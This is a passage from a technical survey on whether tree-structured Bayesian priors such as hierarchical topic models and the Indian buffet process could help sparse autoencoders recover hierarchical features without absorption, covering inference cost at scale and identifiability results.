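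The penalty also takes little computation. An algorithm can apply it in one pass through the tree, from the leaves to the root, shrinking each group of values towards zero. Suppose each step reduces a group's length by 0.25, and the values are 0.8 for "punctuation mark" and 0.2 for "comma". The comma value falls to zero, then the punctuation value falls to 0.55. If both start at 0.2, both end at zero. For the version that uses vector lengths, the pass takes time proportional to the number of latents, as with an L1 penalty. In one test, Jenatton and colleagues fitted a model with about 780,000 variables to gene data from tumours.

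SAE latents can break the rule because they can't be negative. If the starting values are −0.3 for "punctuation mark" and 1 for "comma", the negative value becomes zero before the shrinking starts. The comma value then shrinks to 0.75 and then 0.5, so "comma" remains active without its parent. Jenatton and colleagues point out this exception. They used non-negative values for text, and their method learned topic trees similar to those of hLDA.

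The penalty corresponds to a prior, as the L1 penalty does, but it assumes that the tree is known. Jenatton and colleagues argue that this matters less when the dictionary is learned, because the directions can adapt to whatever tree is given. That flexibility can also bring absorption back. If the tree has an unused node at the top level, a comma latent that points along $p + c$ can move there, where it has no parent and its penalty is only 1.41. The number of top-level nodes therefore acts much like the shortest prefix in a Matryoshka SAE, and someone still has to choose it by hand.

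## How far does inference for these models scale?

Statisticians have fitted a topic tree to 28 billion tokens of text, more than most SAEs train on. But that tree had about 1,700 nodes, and another large run reached about 10,000, whereas SAE dictionaries usually have tens of thousands of latents. The main obstacles to larger trees are the number of passes through the data, the samplers' tendency to get stuck, and the need to choose many active features for each token. Arithmetic is a smaller obstacle, because scoring every activation against 65,536 nodes takes about as much computation as running an SAE's encoder.

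### The cost of one sweep

One sweep of the hLDA sampler redraws every document's path and every word's level. Redrawing the levels takes little computation, since each word has only a few possible levels. Redrawing the paths takes more because the sampler has to calculate how well a document's words fit every node in the tree. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2018) show in *Scalable Training of Hierarchical Topic Models* that this takes up to $N \times T$ operations for $N$ tokens and $T$ topics.

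In the original collapsed sampler, each of these operations is a logarithm. The fit is a product of many small probabilities, so the program adds their logarithms to avoid numbers too small to store. The probabilities come from word counts that change whenever a document moves, so the program has to keep recomputing the logarithms.

Chen and colleagues avoid most of this work with partially collapsed Gibbs sampling. For the largest 95% of topics, the program stores an explicit distribution over words and keeps it fixed for a whole sweep. It computes the logarithms once per sweep, then scores each document by looking them up and adding them. For the smallest 5%, it uses live counts, because moving one document can change a small topic a lot but barely affects a large one.

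With 28 billion tokens and 1,722 topics, a sweep takes up to $4.8 \times 10^{13}$ operations, and the method turns about 95% of them into additions. Filling the stored table for a vocabulary of 100,000 words takes fewer than $2 \times 10^8$ logarithms. In theory, the partially collapsed sampler converges to the same posterior as the original. Chen and colleagues' program sets each stored distribution to its expected value instead of drawing it at random, so this guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

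On 3,000 newspaper articles, the partially collapsed program ran 87 times as fast on a single thread as Blei's public hLDA code. Only a factor of 2.8 came from partial collapse, while 4.5 came from simpler formulas and 7.0 from a memory layout that lets the processor score many topics at once. Partial collapse helps more on larger problems; in another test, its factor rose from 2.1 to 4.6 as the collection grew from 3,000 to 300,000 articles.

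### Runs on large collections

Paisley and colleagues fitted the nHDP to 1.8 million *New York Times* articles and 2.7 million *Wikipedia* pages with stochastic variational inference. This method takes a small batch of documents, estimates which topics appear in them, and adjusts the shared topics as if the whole collection resembled the batch, so it can improve the tree many times in one pass through the data.

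*Large-scale Distributed Dependent Nonparametric Trees* (Hu, Ho and colleagues, 2015) also uses variational inference. Its model extends the tree-structured stick-breaking of Adams and colleagues, which assigns each document to one node. To grow the tree, the program picks a node, favoring nodes with many documents, and adds a child fitted to some of that node's documents. It always accepts the new child at first. Later it tries merging similar siblings, or a child with its parent, and keeps a merge if it improves the variational objective.

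Downey, Bhagavatula and Yang (2015) inferred the largest number of topics in *Efficient Methods for Inferring Large Sparse Topic Hierarchies*. They fixed the shape of the tree by hand and learned only which topic went at each leaf.

| Run | Collection | Topics | Tree | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 8.4 million medical abstracts | Over 10,000 | Learned, 8 levels | 64 cores, 36 hours |
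| Downey and colleagues | 781,000 news articles, 101 million tokens | 1,259,712 | Given in advance | 100 sampling passes |
| Chen and colleagues | 131 million web pages, 28 billion tokens | 1,722 | Learned, 5 levels | 50 machines, 7 hours |

Downey and colleagues reached a million topics with a sampler that skips most of the tree. When it redraws a word's topic, it only enters branches that both the document and the word already use. Multiplying the number of topics by 12 made sampling take less than 1.7 times as long. But more topics didn't always improve predictions. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts held-out words, fell from 637 with 8,748 topics to 593 with 104,976, then rose to 626 with 1,259,712.

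On a smaller news collection, the nHDP's perplexity rose from 1,433 with 18 topics to 1,583 with 972, while LDA's fell from 1,420 to 844 over the same range. The nHDP's results varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that a larger tree can predict worse if inference can't make good use of it.

Chen and colleagues show sensible-looking parts of the tree from their largest run but report no held-out score for it. Their smaller tests also raise doubts about how much the prior determines a tree's size. On 3,000 newspaper articles, they set $\gamma$ to $10^{-40}$, which makes branching almost impossible under the nCRP prior. The sampler still found roughly 100 topics, because the likelihood of a document's words can differ between paths by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

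### Why trees trap samplers

A word in a flat topic model can switch directly to any topic, but in hLDA its topic depends on both the document's path and the word's level on that path. The sampler redraws the path and the levels separately. Chen and colleagues explain that the levels adapt to the current path, so every other path looks worse than it is.

Suppose a document contains "knee" 20 times and its other words fit two paths equally well. The probabilities of "knee" under the topics on these paths are:

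| Path | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, cardiology | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Sport, injuries | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

If the document starts on the medicine path, nearly every "knee" settles at the second level. The sport path is better overall, because placing the word at its third level makes each occurrence ten times as probable, and all 20 together $10^{20}$ times as probable. But the sampler keeps the levels fixed when it evaluates moving the document to another path. Each "knee" would then land in the general sport topic, where it is 1,000 times less probable than under medicine, so the better path scores $10^{60}$ times worse. To leave the medicine path, the sampler would need at least nine of the 20 words at the third level at the same moment, and each is there only about one time in a thousand.

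To fix this, Chen and colleagues ignore the current levels during the first 32 sweeps. Their program scores each path by averaging its probability over several random assignments of words to levels. If a random assignment puts ten of the "knee" words at each of the two levels, the sport path scores $10^{10}$ times higher. After these sweeps, the program returns to ordinary sampling. It also adds documents in small batches at the start, so that the first ones can shape the tree before it adds the rest.

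They measured the effect on about 19,000 newsgroup messages. They report perplexity and how accurately a classifier identified a message's newsgroup from its words and hLDA topics. Without the topics, the classifier's accuracy was 81.8%.

| Sampler | Perplexity without remedy | With remedy | Accuracy without remedy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 8,168 | 6,500 | 82.8% | 83.4% |
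| Partially collapsed | 8,228 | 7,382 | 81.2% | 82.8% |

The number of topics can differ between runs, which makes these perplexities hard to compare. Chen and colleagues compared models with similar numbers of topics on two other collections, and the remedy still helped both samplers. These comparisons show that it finds a better tree, though not necessarily the best one.

Feature absorption can trap a sampler in the same way. Once the comma latent points along $p + c$, turning on the punctuation latent for a comma would count $p$ twice, so the sampler leaves it off. While the punctuation latent is off for commas, $p + c$ remains the best direction for the comma latent. To escape, the sampler would have to remove $p$ from the comma latent and turn on the punctuation latent for every comma at the same time. A sampler that makes only one of these changes at a time might never reach the unabsorbed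 dictionary, even if the tree prior favors it.

### The scale of SAE training

Most recent public SAEs have between 16,000 and 262,000 latents. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents the Qwen team's SAEs for every layer of seven language models, with about 32,000 to 128,000 latents each, of which 50 or 100 are active per token. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope 2, which have about 16,000 or 262,000 latents. These SAEs were trained with a Matryoshka loss, so the choice of prefix lengths already affects a major public release.

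Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually takes billions of tokens. Each SAE in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) has 65,536 latents and trains on one billion tokens. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of up to about 65,000 latents on five to nine billion tokens, using 14 GPUs.

Sparse autoencoders can have much larger dictionaries. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained one with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, and only 7% of its latents were permanently inactive. They found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows roughly as the dictionary size to the power 0.6 or 0.65, so a dictionary eight times as large needs about 3.5 to 4 times as many tokens.

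To compare this with a tree, take the 500 million activations of width 2,304 in the main Matryoshka run. Scoring each one against 65,536 nodes takes

$$5 \times 10^8 \times 2{,}304 \times 65{,}536 \approx 7.5 \times 10^{16}$$

multiply-adds. That is also the cost of running the SAE's encoder once over the same data, because the encoder multiplies each activation by one direction per latent. A GPU that sustains $10^{14}$ multiply-adds per second would finish in about 13 minutes.

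This is about 1,600 times as much computation as a sweep took in Chen and colleagues' largest run, even though that run had 56 times as many tokens. Scoring an activation against a direction takes 2,304 multiplications, compared with one lookup to score a word against a topic. The fast topic samplers also depend on zeros, which are common because most words never occur in most topics, whereas an activation has at least a small overlap with almost every direction.

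A parent constraint could restore some of the savings in computation, because a program could skip every feature whose parent is inactive. Suppose 65,536 features consist of 256 parents with 255 children each, and 20 parents are active on a token. The program would need to score 5,356 features, about a twelfth of the total. But if it wrongly treats a parent as inactive, it never checks that parent's children.

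### Many sweeps, many processors

Samplers need many passes over the data, whereas SAEs can learn from one. In *Sparse Parallel Training of Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Topic Models*, Terenin, Magnusson and Jonsson (2019) ran 20,000 sweeps over 768 million tokens of medical abstracts. They used a flat model and exploited sparsity to complete each sweep in about 12 seconds on 20 threads. At 13 minutes per sweep, 20,000 sweeps over the activations would take nearly six months on the hypothetical GPU, while Downey and colleagues' 100 passes would take about 21 hours.

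Every sweep also needs the same activations, so the language model has to recompute them each time unless they are stored. Storing 500 million of them at two bytes per number takes about 2.3 terabytes. SAE training and stochastic variational inference can both discard each batch after using it. This makes stochastic variational inference better suited to activations than a sampler that has to store every token's current features.

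An exact collapsed sampler is difficult to run in parallel because it must update its counts after each document before starting the next. Chen and colleagues allowed the counts on each machine to be slightly out of date. Their program ran about seven times as fast on 100 processors as on 10, and perplexity rose slightly only with more than 80 processors.

Changes to the tree itself are harder to parallelize. Hu and colleagues tested an earlier parallel sampler in which all processors shared one tree, and found that eight cores made it only 1.37 times as fast, because processors kept waiting while others added or deleted nodes. Their own program keeps the tree fixed while machines process documents independently, then has each machine add and merge nodes in its own part of the tree, and repeats these two phases. It ran 3.85 times as fast on four machines as on one. The same schedule could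 work for activations, with ordinary batch training between occasional changes to the tree.

### Choosing many features at once

An nCRP sampler chooses one path per document, so it has at most 1,722 choices in a tree with 1,722 nodes, including new branches. A token with 40 active features out of 65,536 has about $10^{145}$ possible feature combinations. A parent constraint rules out many of them, but far too many remain to score one by one.

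*Scaling the Indian Buffet Process via Submodular Maximization* (Reed and Ghahramani, 2013) replaces sampling for the Indian buffet process (IBP) with a greedy search for a good set of features. The search's running time grows in proportion to the amount of data, and Reed and Ghahramani tested it on the largest datasets analysed with an IBP at the time. They prove that the greedy solution scores at least a third as high as the best one, but this guarantee is weakened by the constant they first add to the score to keep it from being negative.

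Sampling can also run in parallel. *Parallel Markov Chain Monte Carlo for the Indian Buffet Process* (2017) describes a sampler that keeps the parameters of existing features explicit, so processors can update different items independently. It integrates out parameters only when proposing new features, much as partially collapsed hLDA does for its smallest topics. The sampler converges to the exact posterior, but sending summaries and new parameters between processors can become a bottleneck. With 65,536 features, a table of how often each pair occurs together would have about two billion entries.

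The beta diffusion tree is much further from this scale because its sampler has to invert matrices. With 65,536 features, 500 million tokens and four proposals per token, the inversions would take about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations per sweep, over seven million times as many as scoring every activation once. Keeping the feature directions explicit, as an SAE does, would avoid the inversions.

The closest test at SAE scale is BeFOND, a model from Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. Each latent is either on or off, and the model learns a separate prior probability for each one. This resembles an IBP truncated to a fixed number of features, but without strengths. Instead of using an encoder, BeFOND repeatedly revises its estimate $r_i$ of the probability that latent $i$ is on. With noise of variance 1, the estimates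 settle where

$$\log\frac{r_i}{1-r_i} = u_i + \phi_i \cdot \Big(x - \sum_{j \neq i} r_j \phi_j\Big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\phi_i\|^2.$$

Here $u_i$ is the prior log-odds and $\phi_i$ is the latent's direction. The expression in brackets is the part of the activation that the other latents don't explain.

Suppose two directions have squared length 20 and dot product 16, their latents each have prior log-odds of −4, and the activation equals the first direction. If we ignore the other latent in each calculation, the first latent has a 99.8% probability of being on and the second has 88%. Once we account for the first latent, the second's probability falls below one in a million. But if we update both at once from their initial estimates, each calculation treats the other latent as probably on, so both switch off, and in the next round both switch on again. BeFOND avoids these jumps by moving each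 latent's estimate only part of the way to its new value at each step.

Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND on 50 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B, with up to 524,288 latents. At that size, a classifier using a single latent averaged 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a Matryoshka SAE trained on the same number of tokens. BeFOND also beat an SAE from the original Gemma Scope release trained on eight billion tokens, 160 times as many. On a test of changing one attribute of a concept without affecting others, BeFOND scored 0.827, while the best ordinary SAE trained on 50 million tokens scored 0.748.

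Repeated inference alone doesn't explain these results. A more conventional variational method with 20 steps per input reached only 75.1% accuracy, below the SAEs. BeFOND also saves less computation than data. It used ten steps per input at evaluation, and each step can take about as much computation as two encoder passes. If training uses the same number of steps, inference on 50 million tokens takes about as much computation as encoding a billion, not counting BeFOND's dictionary updates, which are also more computationally intensive.

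BeFOND makes inference over half a million on/off latents look feasible, but it uses a fixed dictionary size and a prior that treats the latents as independent. During inference, it approximates each token's posterior as a product of independent probabilities. Even with a tree prior, this approximation could assign some probability to "comma" being on while "punctuation mark" is off. Vafaii and colleagues plan to add interactions between pairs of latents, the kind of dependence a parent constraint needs.

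## Can the true tree be identified from data?

Faster inference is useful only if the data favours the right tree. A model is identifiable if different parameter values always imply different distributions of data, apart from harmless changes such as renumbering the features. Unlimited data would then reveal the true values, up to those changes. Nested dropout has a unique best solution in the linear case, but a tree of features needs extra assumptions to be identifiable, even if it has only one parent and one child.

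### One parent and one child

Suppose half of all tokens are punctuation marks and 30% of these are commas, so commas make up 15% of tokens. The activation is $p + c$ on commas, $p$ on other punctuation marks and zero elsewhere. The dictionaries $\{p, c\}$ and $\{p, p+c\}$ again fit equally well, so only the prior can distinguish between them.

One way to compare priors is the average negative log probability that each gives to a token's pattern of active latents, once its activation rates match the data. The unit is the nat, and one extra nat makes a pattern about 2.7 times less probable. A latent that is active at rate $q$, independently of the others, costs

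$$H(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

| Dictionary | Prior | Calculation | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{p, c\}$ | Independent latents | $H(0.5) + H(0.15)$ | 1.116 |
| $\{p, p+c\}$ | Independent latents | $H(0.35) + H(0.15)$ | 1.070 |
| $\{p, c\}$ | Parent constraint | $H(0.5) + 0.5\,H(0.3)$ | 0.999 |
| Three cluster centres | One cluster per token | Entropy of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 | 0.999 |

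With independent latents, absorption saves 0.046 nats per token. After 1,000 tokens, the absorbed dictionary is about $7 \times 10^{19}$ times as probable as the true one. This prior favours absorption whenever the parent is active on at most half of inputs, which is true of nearly all SAE latents, because absorption moves the parent latent's rate further from one half, where entropy is highest.

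The parent constraint reverses the result. "Comma" now contributes a term to the prior only on punctuation marks, and the true dictionary beats the absorbed one with independent latents by a factor of about $10^{31}$ over the same 1,000 tokens.

But 0.999 is the entropy of the three kinds of token, the lowest value that any prior can reach. A flat clustering with centres at zero, $p$ and $p + c$ reaches it too. So does a tree in which "punctuation mark" has two children, "comma" and "other mark", exactly one of which is active. More data can't distinguish these structures, so the choice among them depends on their prior probabilities.

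Adding more features rules out plain clustering but not every alternative to the tree. For ten independent parent-child pairs, plain clustering needs $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ clusters, each with its own centre, whereas the tree needs only 20 directions. A model that makes ten separate three-way choices, each between nothing, $p$ and $p + c$, also needs 20 directions and is as complex as the tree.

### How much of the parent belongs in the child?

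Real-valued latents add a second ambiguity. For any $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$(1-t)\,p + (c + tp) = p + c.$$

The dictionary $\{p, c + tp\}$ therefore fits equally well if the parent latent has strength $1 - t$ on commas. The parent latent stays active for every $t$ below 1, so the parent constraint holds. This is the partial absorption that *SAEBench* describes, in which the general latent fires weakly.

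Sparsity penalties are not minimized at $t = 0$. With every direction at unit length, the L1 penalty on a comma is $(1-t) + \sqrt{1+t^2}$, which falls steadily as $t$ rises from 0 to 1. The tree penalty of Jenatton and colleagues discourages full absorption, but its minimum is 2.30 at $t \approx 0.31$, compared with 2.41 at $t = 0$. Minimizing it would mix part of the parent into the child even with the correct tree.

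Two further assumptions can remove the ambiguity. The first is that a child's direction is perpendicular to its parent's. Since $p$ and $c + tp$ have dot product $t$, this forces $t$ to be zero. Researchers would have to measure whether a given model arranges its features this way.

The other is that strengths vary independently. Let the true strengths on a comma be $s_p$ and $s_c$. Under the dictionary $\{p, c + tp\}$, the parent latent's strength becomes $s_p - t s_c$, which is negatively correlated with the comma latent's strength. A prior that assumes independent strengths penalises this correlation. If both strengths follow normal distributions with equal variance, $t = 0.5$ lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.11 nats per comma, so 100 commas favour $t = 0$ by a factor of about 70,000. The other punctuation marks also help, because they fix the direction of $p$.

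The independence assumption can also favor the wrong child direction. If $s_p$ tends to rise by 0.3 for every unit increase in $s_c$, the two latents become uncorrelated at $t = 0.3$. The posterior would then concentrate around a child direction that includes 0.3 times the parent direction, and more data would concentrate it further around that wrong direction.

### A theorem for topic trees

*Learning Topic Hierarchies by Tree-Directed Latent Variable Models* (Chakraborty, Lei and Nguyen, 2024) proves that a tree of topics is identifiable under fairly mild conditions. In its model, as in hierarchical LDA, each document uses only the topics on one path. But the tree is finite, each path has a fixed probability, and a document's topic weights come from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$.

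The proof treats each topic as a point whose coordinates are its word probabilities. If a path has three topics, the word probabilities of its documents lie inside a triangle with those topics at the corners. Paths that share topics have triangles that share corners. We can estimate a document's position only roughly if it is short, but almost exactly if it is very long. Recovering the tree then means finding the triangles that make up the cloud of documents.

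There are three main conditions:

- Every path has a positive probability.
- Two paths whose shapes have the same dimension must not span the same flat space. Two triangles, for example, must not lie in the same plane.
- No topic is a weighted average of the other topics on its path.

The proof starts with the shape of lowest dimension. No other path contributes a positive share of documents within the flat space that this shape spans, so the shape's distribution can be separated from the rest. The proof then removes that shape and repeats. The first two conditions identify the number of paths, their probabilities and their shapes. The third identifies the individual topics at the corners, and therefore which paths share which topics.

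Without the second condition, different sets of shared topics can produce the same documents. For example, if documents are spread evenly over a rectangle with a topic at each corner, the rectangle can be cut into two triangles along either diagonal. The triangles share the two topics at the ends of the diagonal, so the shared topics depend on which diagonal is chosen.

The order of topics along an unbranched stretch of the tree also remains unknown. If "sport" and "football" always appear in the same documents, this model can't determine which one is the parent. Chakraborty and colleagues met this problem in a tree they fitted to 641 *New York Times* articles, where each node on the second-lowest level had only one child. The order of features is easier to determine, as long as the parent is active on some tokens where the child is not.

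### How much data the topic tree needs

Identifiability concerns unlimited data, so Chakraborty and colleagues also derived a contraction rate, which bounds how far the posterior is likely to be from the truth with a finite amount. For $m$ documents of $n$ words and a tree with $J$ levels, the error is at most proportional to

$$\left[\log(\max(m,n))\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{n}\right)\right]^{\frac{1}{2(J\max(1,\alpha)-1)}}.$$

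The error here is the distance between the true and estimated unions of shapes. The result assumes that the analyst already knows the shape of the tree and the value of $\alpha$, and that all paths have the same length.

With three levels and $\alpha \le 1$, the exponent is 1/4. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 16 times as many documents, each 16 times as long. With five levels, both factors rise to 256. In simulations, the error fell faster than the bound implies. With three-level trees of five and seven topics, it halved when the number of documents rose about fourfold, even though document length stayed fixed. Longer documents reduced the error in the seven-topic tree but did not seem essential. The researchers conclude that their bound is probably too pessimistic.

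Those simulations gave the sampler the true tree shape, and it still sometimes failed. In one run, it found a topic close to each true topic but put the true root at a leaf, and 10,000 iterations did not correct the error. A researcher who only checked whether the learned topics matched the true ones would have missed it. Running eight samplers and keeping the one with the highest likelihood recovered the right sharing structure in every reported trial.

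In another experiment, the researchers fitted eight candidate trees to 280 documents of 60 words each and scored them on 120 others. They did this for ten simulated collections. The true tree had five topics and scored higher than the four other five-topic candidates, but three larger trees that contained it scored almost as well. The extra paths in these larger trees had very low estimated probabilities, which is a useful warning sign. Held-out likelihood can therefore rule out a wrong arrangement, but a good score doesn't show that every branch of a larger tree is real.

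### What carries over to activations

The geometry carries over best to activations. Tokens with the same active features have activations in the region spanned by those features' directions, and different sets of features usually span different spaces. These regions are cones rather than triangles because feature strengths don't have to add up to 1.

The theorem also clarifies the ambiguity over $t$. A Dirichlet distribution puts some documents near every corner of the triangle, including documents that draw almost all their words from the most specific topic. The corresponding comma tokens would have a strong $c$ and hardly any $p$. If the parent's strength is always at least 0.3 times the child's, no such tokens exist, and a cone with an edge at $c + 0.3p$ also contains all the data.

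The remaining requirements are harder to meet:

- **A finite tree with few paths.** The theorem doesn't cover the infinite trees of the nCRP. It also relies on collecting many documents from each path, whereas most combinations of active features would never occur on two tokens.
- **Long documents.** A program can read an activation exactly, but an activation is not an exact sum of a few features. The main Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B left 30% of the variance unexplained, and this remainder blurs each token's position, as a short document does.
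- **A correctly specified model.** The theorem assumes that the data really came from such a tree. If some features spread across several interacting subspaces, as in the counterexamples of Barez and colleagues, the posterior may settle on the tree that fits best even though no tree is correct.

An identifiability theorem for activations would therefore have to combine evidence about "comma" across tokens whose other features vary widely. The topic theorem doesn't do this, because it treats each path as a separate component.

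### Spurious branches

Nonparametric priors can also lead to the wrong number of clusters, even with unlimited data. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) fits a Dirichlet process mixture of normal distributions, with the correct variance, to data from a single normal distribution. As the amount of data grows, the posterior probability of a single cluster goes to 0, when it should go to 1.

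A rough calculation with the CRP shows why. If all $n$ customers sit at one table, moving one of them to a new table multiplies the probability of the seating by $\gamma/(n-1)$. There are $n$ such seatings, so together they are about $\gamma$ times as probable as the original, however large $n$ is. Similarly, the seatings that move a group of $k$ customers are together about $\gamma/k$ times as probable as the original. The data doesn't rule these seatings out, because their likelihood relative to the one-table seating averages about 1. The total odds against a single cluster are therefore at least about $\gamma(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots)$, which grows without limit as more data allows larger groups.

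In a second paper, *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), Miller and Harrison extended the result to a broad class of mixtures, including those with several true clusters. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends it further and notes that the extra clusters tend to be small. The nCRP places a CRP at every node, so it will probably produce small spurious branches too.

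It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) points out that nobody knows how quickly the problem appears, and that the concentration parameter may matter more with limited data. In simulations by Blei and colleagues, the CRP estimated the number of topics well, but SAEs train on far more data than those simulations used.

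An analyst can address the inconsistency by merging similar clusters and removing tiny ones after fitting, or by putting a suitable prior on $\gamma$. With language models, removing tiny branches can also discard real features, because some are very rare. Another option is a mixture of finite mixtures, which has a prior over finite numbers of clusters. If the data are continuous and the mixture is identifiable, its posterior converges to the true number of clusters, but computation is harder when there are many. The inconsistency result also assumes that the true number is finite. If new features keep appearing as the text collection grows, a prior that keeps adding them is less of a mistake.

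### Shared features don't determine a tree

Theorists studying the Indian buffet process have mostly focused on a simpler target than the feature table $Z$. Chen and colleagues, in their analysis of the phylogenetic version, assume that each item's data is the sum of its features' normally distributed contributions, plus noise. The distribution of the data then depends on $Z$ only through $ZZ^{\mathsf T}$, a matrix that counts how many features each pair of items shares.

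These counts may not reveal whether there is a hierarchy. Consider two ways of giving features to three tokens:

| Structure | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared parent, three private children | P, A | P, B | P, C |
| Three features, each shared by a pair | X, Y | X, Z | Y, Z |

In both cases, every token has two features and every pair of tokens shares one. The two structures therefore produce the same distribution of data under this model, although only the first is a tree. Any preference between them has to come from the prior. A model with positive or otherwise non-normal contributions might distinguish them.

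Chen and colleagues prove that the posterior for the shared-feature counts converges, with a squared error of at most about $K^4n^3/p$ for $n$ items, $K$ features and $p$ measurements per item. The proof requires $nK^2$ to be small compared with $p$. A useful tree over the items improves the rate, and a wrong tree gives a rate no worse than that of the ordinary IBP. *Posterior Contraction Rate of Sparse Latent Feature Models with Application to Proteomics* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) shows that when features are sparse, $p$ has to grow only slightly faster than $n$, rather than faster than $n^3$ as in the earlier result.

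Activations are at the opposite extreme, with 2,304 measurements for each of 500 million tokens in the main Matryoshka run, and neither theorem covers that case. Both theorems also concern a tree over the items, so they don't establish whether a beta diffusion tree, which connects features, would converge.

### Models with identifiable layers

Some models with several layers of discrete hidden variables are identifiable. *Bayesian Pyramids* (2021) describes a network with a single variable at the top, more variables in each layer below, and the data at the bottom. Arrows run only from one layer to the next, and a binary matrix specifies which variables are connected. *Deep Discrete Encoders* (Lee and Gu, 2025) gives identifiability conditions for models with several binary layers and many types of data. These conditions imply that layers get smaller with depth, and the paper's parameter estimates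 converge to the true values.

This pyramid shape suits a hierarchy with a few general features and many specific ones. But an arrow in these models means that one variable affects another's probability, so a child can be active without its parent. A child can also have several parents. The pyramid also fits superposition poorly, because a pyramid over 2,304 activation coordinates would have fewer than 2,304 features in its lowest hidden layer, whereas many SAEs have tens of thousands of features.

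One could instead fit the hierarchy to an SAE's latents. The layers might then be identifiable, but they would describe the SAE's latents, including any that have absorbed their parents. For example, if a comma latent never fires together with the punctuation latent, the two would look like mutually exclusive alternatives instead of child and parent.

### What SAEs recover

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that an SAE's dictionary can also be identifiable without a tree, based on a theorem from sparse dictionary learning. Suppose every activation is an exact sum of at most $k$ dictionary directions, and no two codes with at most $k$ active latents produce the same activation. If the data also covers enough combinations of features, any two dictionaries that meet these conditions must be the same, apart from the order and scaling of their latents.

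The theorem requires a very large range of combinations. For a toy problem with 16 features, three of them active at a time, it gives 940,800 as a sufficient number of examples. Song and colleagues used only 50,000, and an SAE that keeps the $k$ largest latents still reached an average similarity of 0.97 with the true directions, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. The theorem's number is far higher than necessary, at least in that case.

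Hierarchy violates the theorem's conditions in a different way, because some combinations of features never occur, however much data one collects. For example, "comma" ($c$) never occurs without "punctuation mark" ($p$). Two different dictionaries, $\{p, c\}$ and $\{p, p+c\}$, then both reconstruct the data with at most two active latents. The theorem therefore doesn't cover hierarchical features, for which a tree prior would be most useful.

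Song and colleagues also measured how well separate training runs agree on real activations. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 500 million tokens, and matched the latents of each pair of runs one to one. SAEs that keep the $k$ largest latents reached an average similarity of about 0.80. Earlier work had found that standard SAEs sometimes share only 30% of their features between runs. Similarity was 0.96 for the most frequently active latents but only 0.51 for the rarest. In a tree, the rarest features would mostly be near the leaves, so runs would probably agree less about the leaves than about the top.

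A dictionary that is too large also reduces agreement between runs. In a simulation with 80 true features and 160 latents, the learned directions had a similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, but only 0.77 to those from other runs. Each run had several good candidates for the same feature and could learn different ones. Two runs can also agree and both be wrong, if both learn the absorbed dictionary.

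### When absorption is the best solution

The loss itself can guarantee that result. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy under an L1 penalty. Roughly, while one latent is off, the others must still vary over enough of their range. "Comma" is always off when "punctuation mark" is off, so the pair violates this condition. Two latents in a strict parent-child relationship therefore cannot both appear in an optimal dictionary unless their directions are identical. The comma formula shows the same thing, because the L1 penalty starts to fall as soon as $t$ rises above zero.

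Absorption removes the violation by making the two latents mutually exclusive. Independent features that each vary fully while the others are off also pass the test, which explains why SAEs recover unrelated features more easily.

Dorrell checked an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents. When the same SAE processed French text, German text or computer code, violations appeared, many of them hierarchical. On French text, for instance, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they describe an ideal dictionary without the limits of a real encoder. Still, the absence of parent-child pairs from an ordinary SAE is not evidence that the language model lacks a hierarchy.

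Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse a different failure, which they also call absorption. In their model, a parent direction $v$ has several children with directions $v + \alpha r_i$, where the $r_i$ are perpendicular to $v$ and to one another, and $\alpha$ here sets the size of each child's own part. When $k$ children are active together, the SAE could use one latent for each or a single latent for $v$. If each active latent costs $\lambda$, the two choices cost

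$$\lambda k \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda + \alpha^2 k.$$

The single latent has a lower loss when $\lambda$ exceeds $\alpha^2k/(k-1)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, this threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.33 for four. Here the children are merged into the parent, whereas in the comma example the child absorbs the parent's direction.

The true tree would have one latent for $v$ and one for each $r_i$. It also reconstructs the activation perfectly, but it needs $k + 1$ active latents, so its loss is always higher than with the $k$ child latents. If Matryoshka training fixes the first latent at $v$, adding a latent for each $r_i$ lowers the loss only when $\lambda$ is below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues put this threshold at $\alpha^2$, which is 0.25 in this example. With $\lambda = 0.3$ and four active children, an ordinary SAE would keep the children, while a Matryoshka SAE would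 drop their details. This prediction assumes that the first latent points along the parent.

Trained SAEs matched the main formula in 12 of 16 simulated settings. The researchers then tested Pythia-160M on groups of related words from WordNet, a database of word relationships. They predicted that groups with lower thresholds would have decoder directions more similar to the parent than to the children. Their preregistered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, the opposite of the prediction, which they traced to differences in group size. They then developed a second measure, which gave the predicted negative correlations on held-out groups, −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers. Because they developed this measure after the first one failed, it needs replication on other models.

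### An identifiable feature may not be one the network uses

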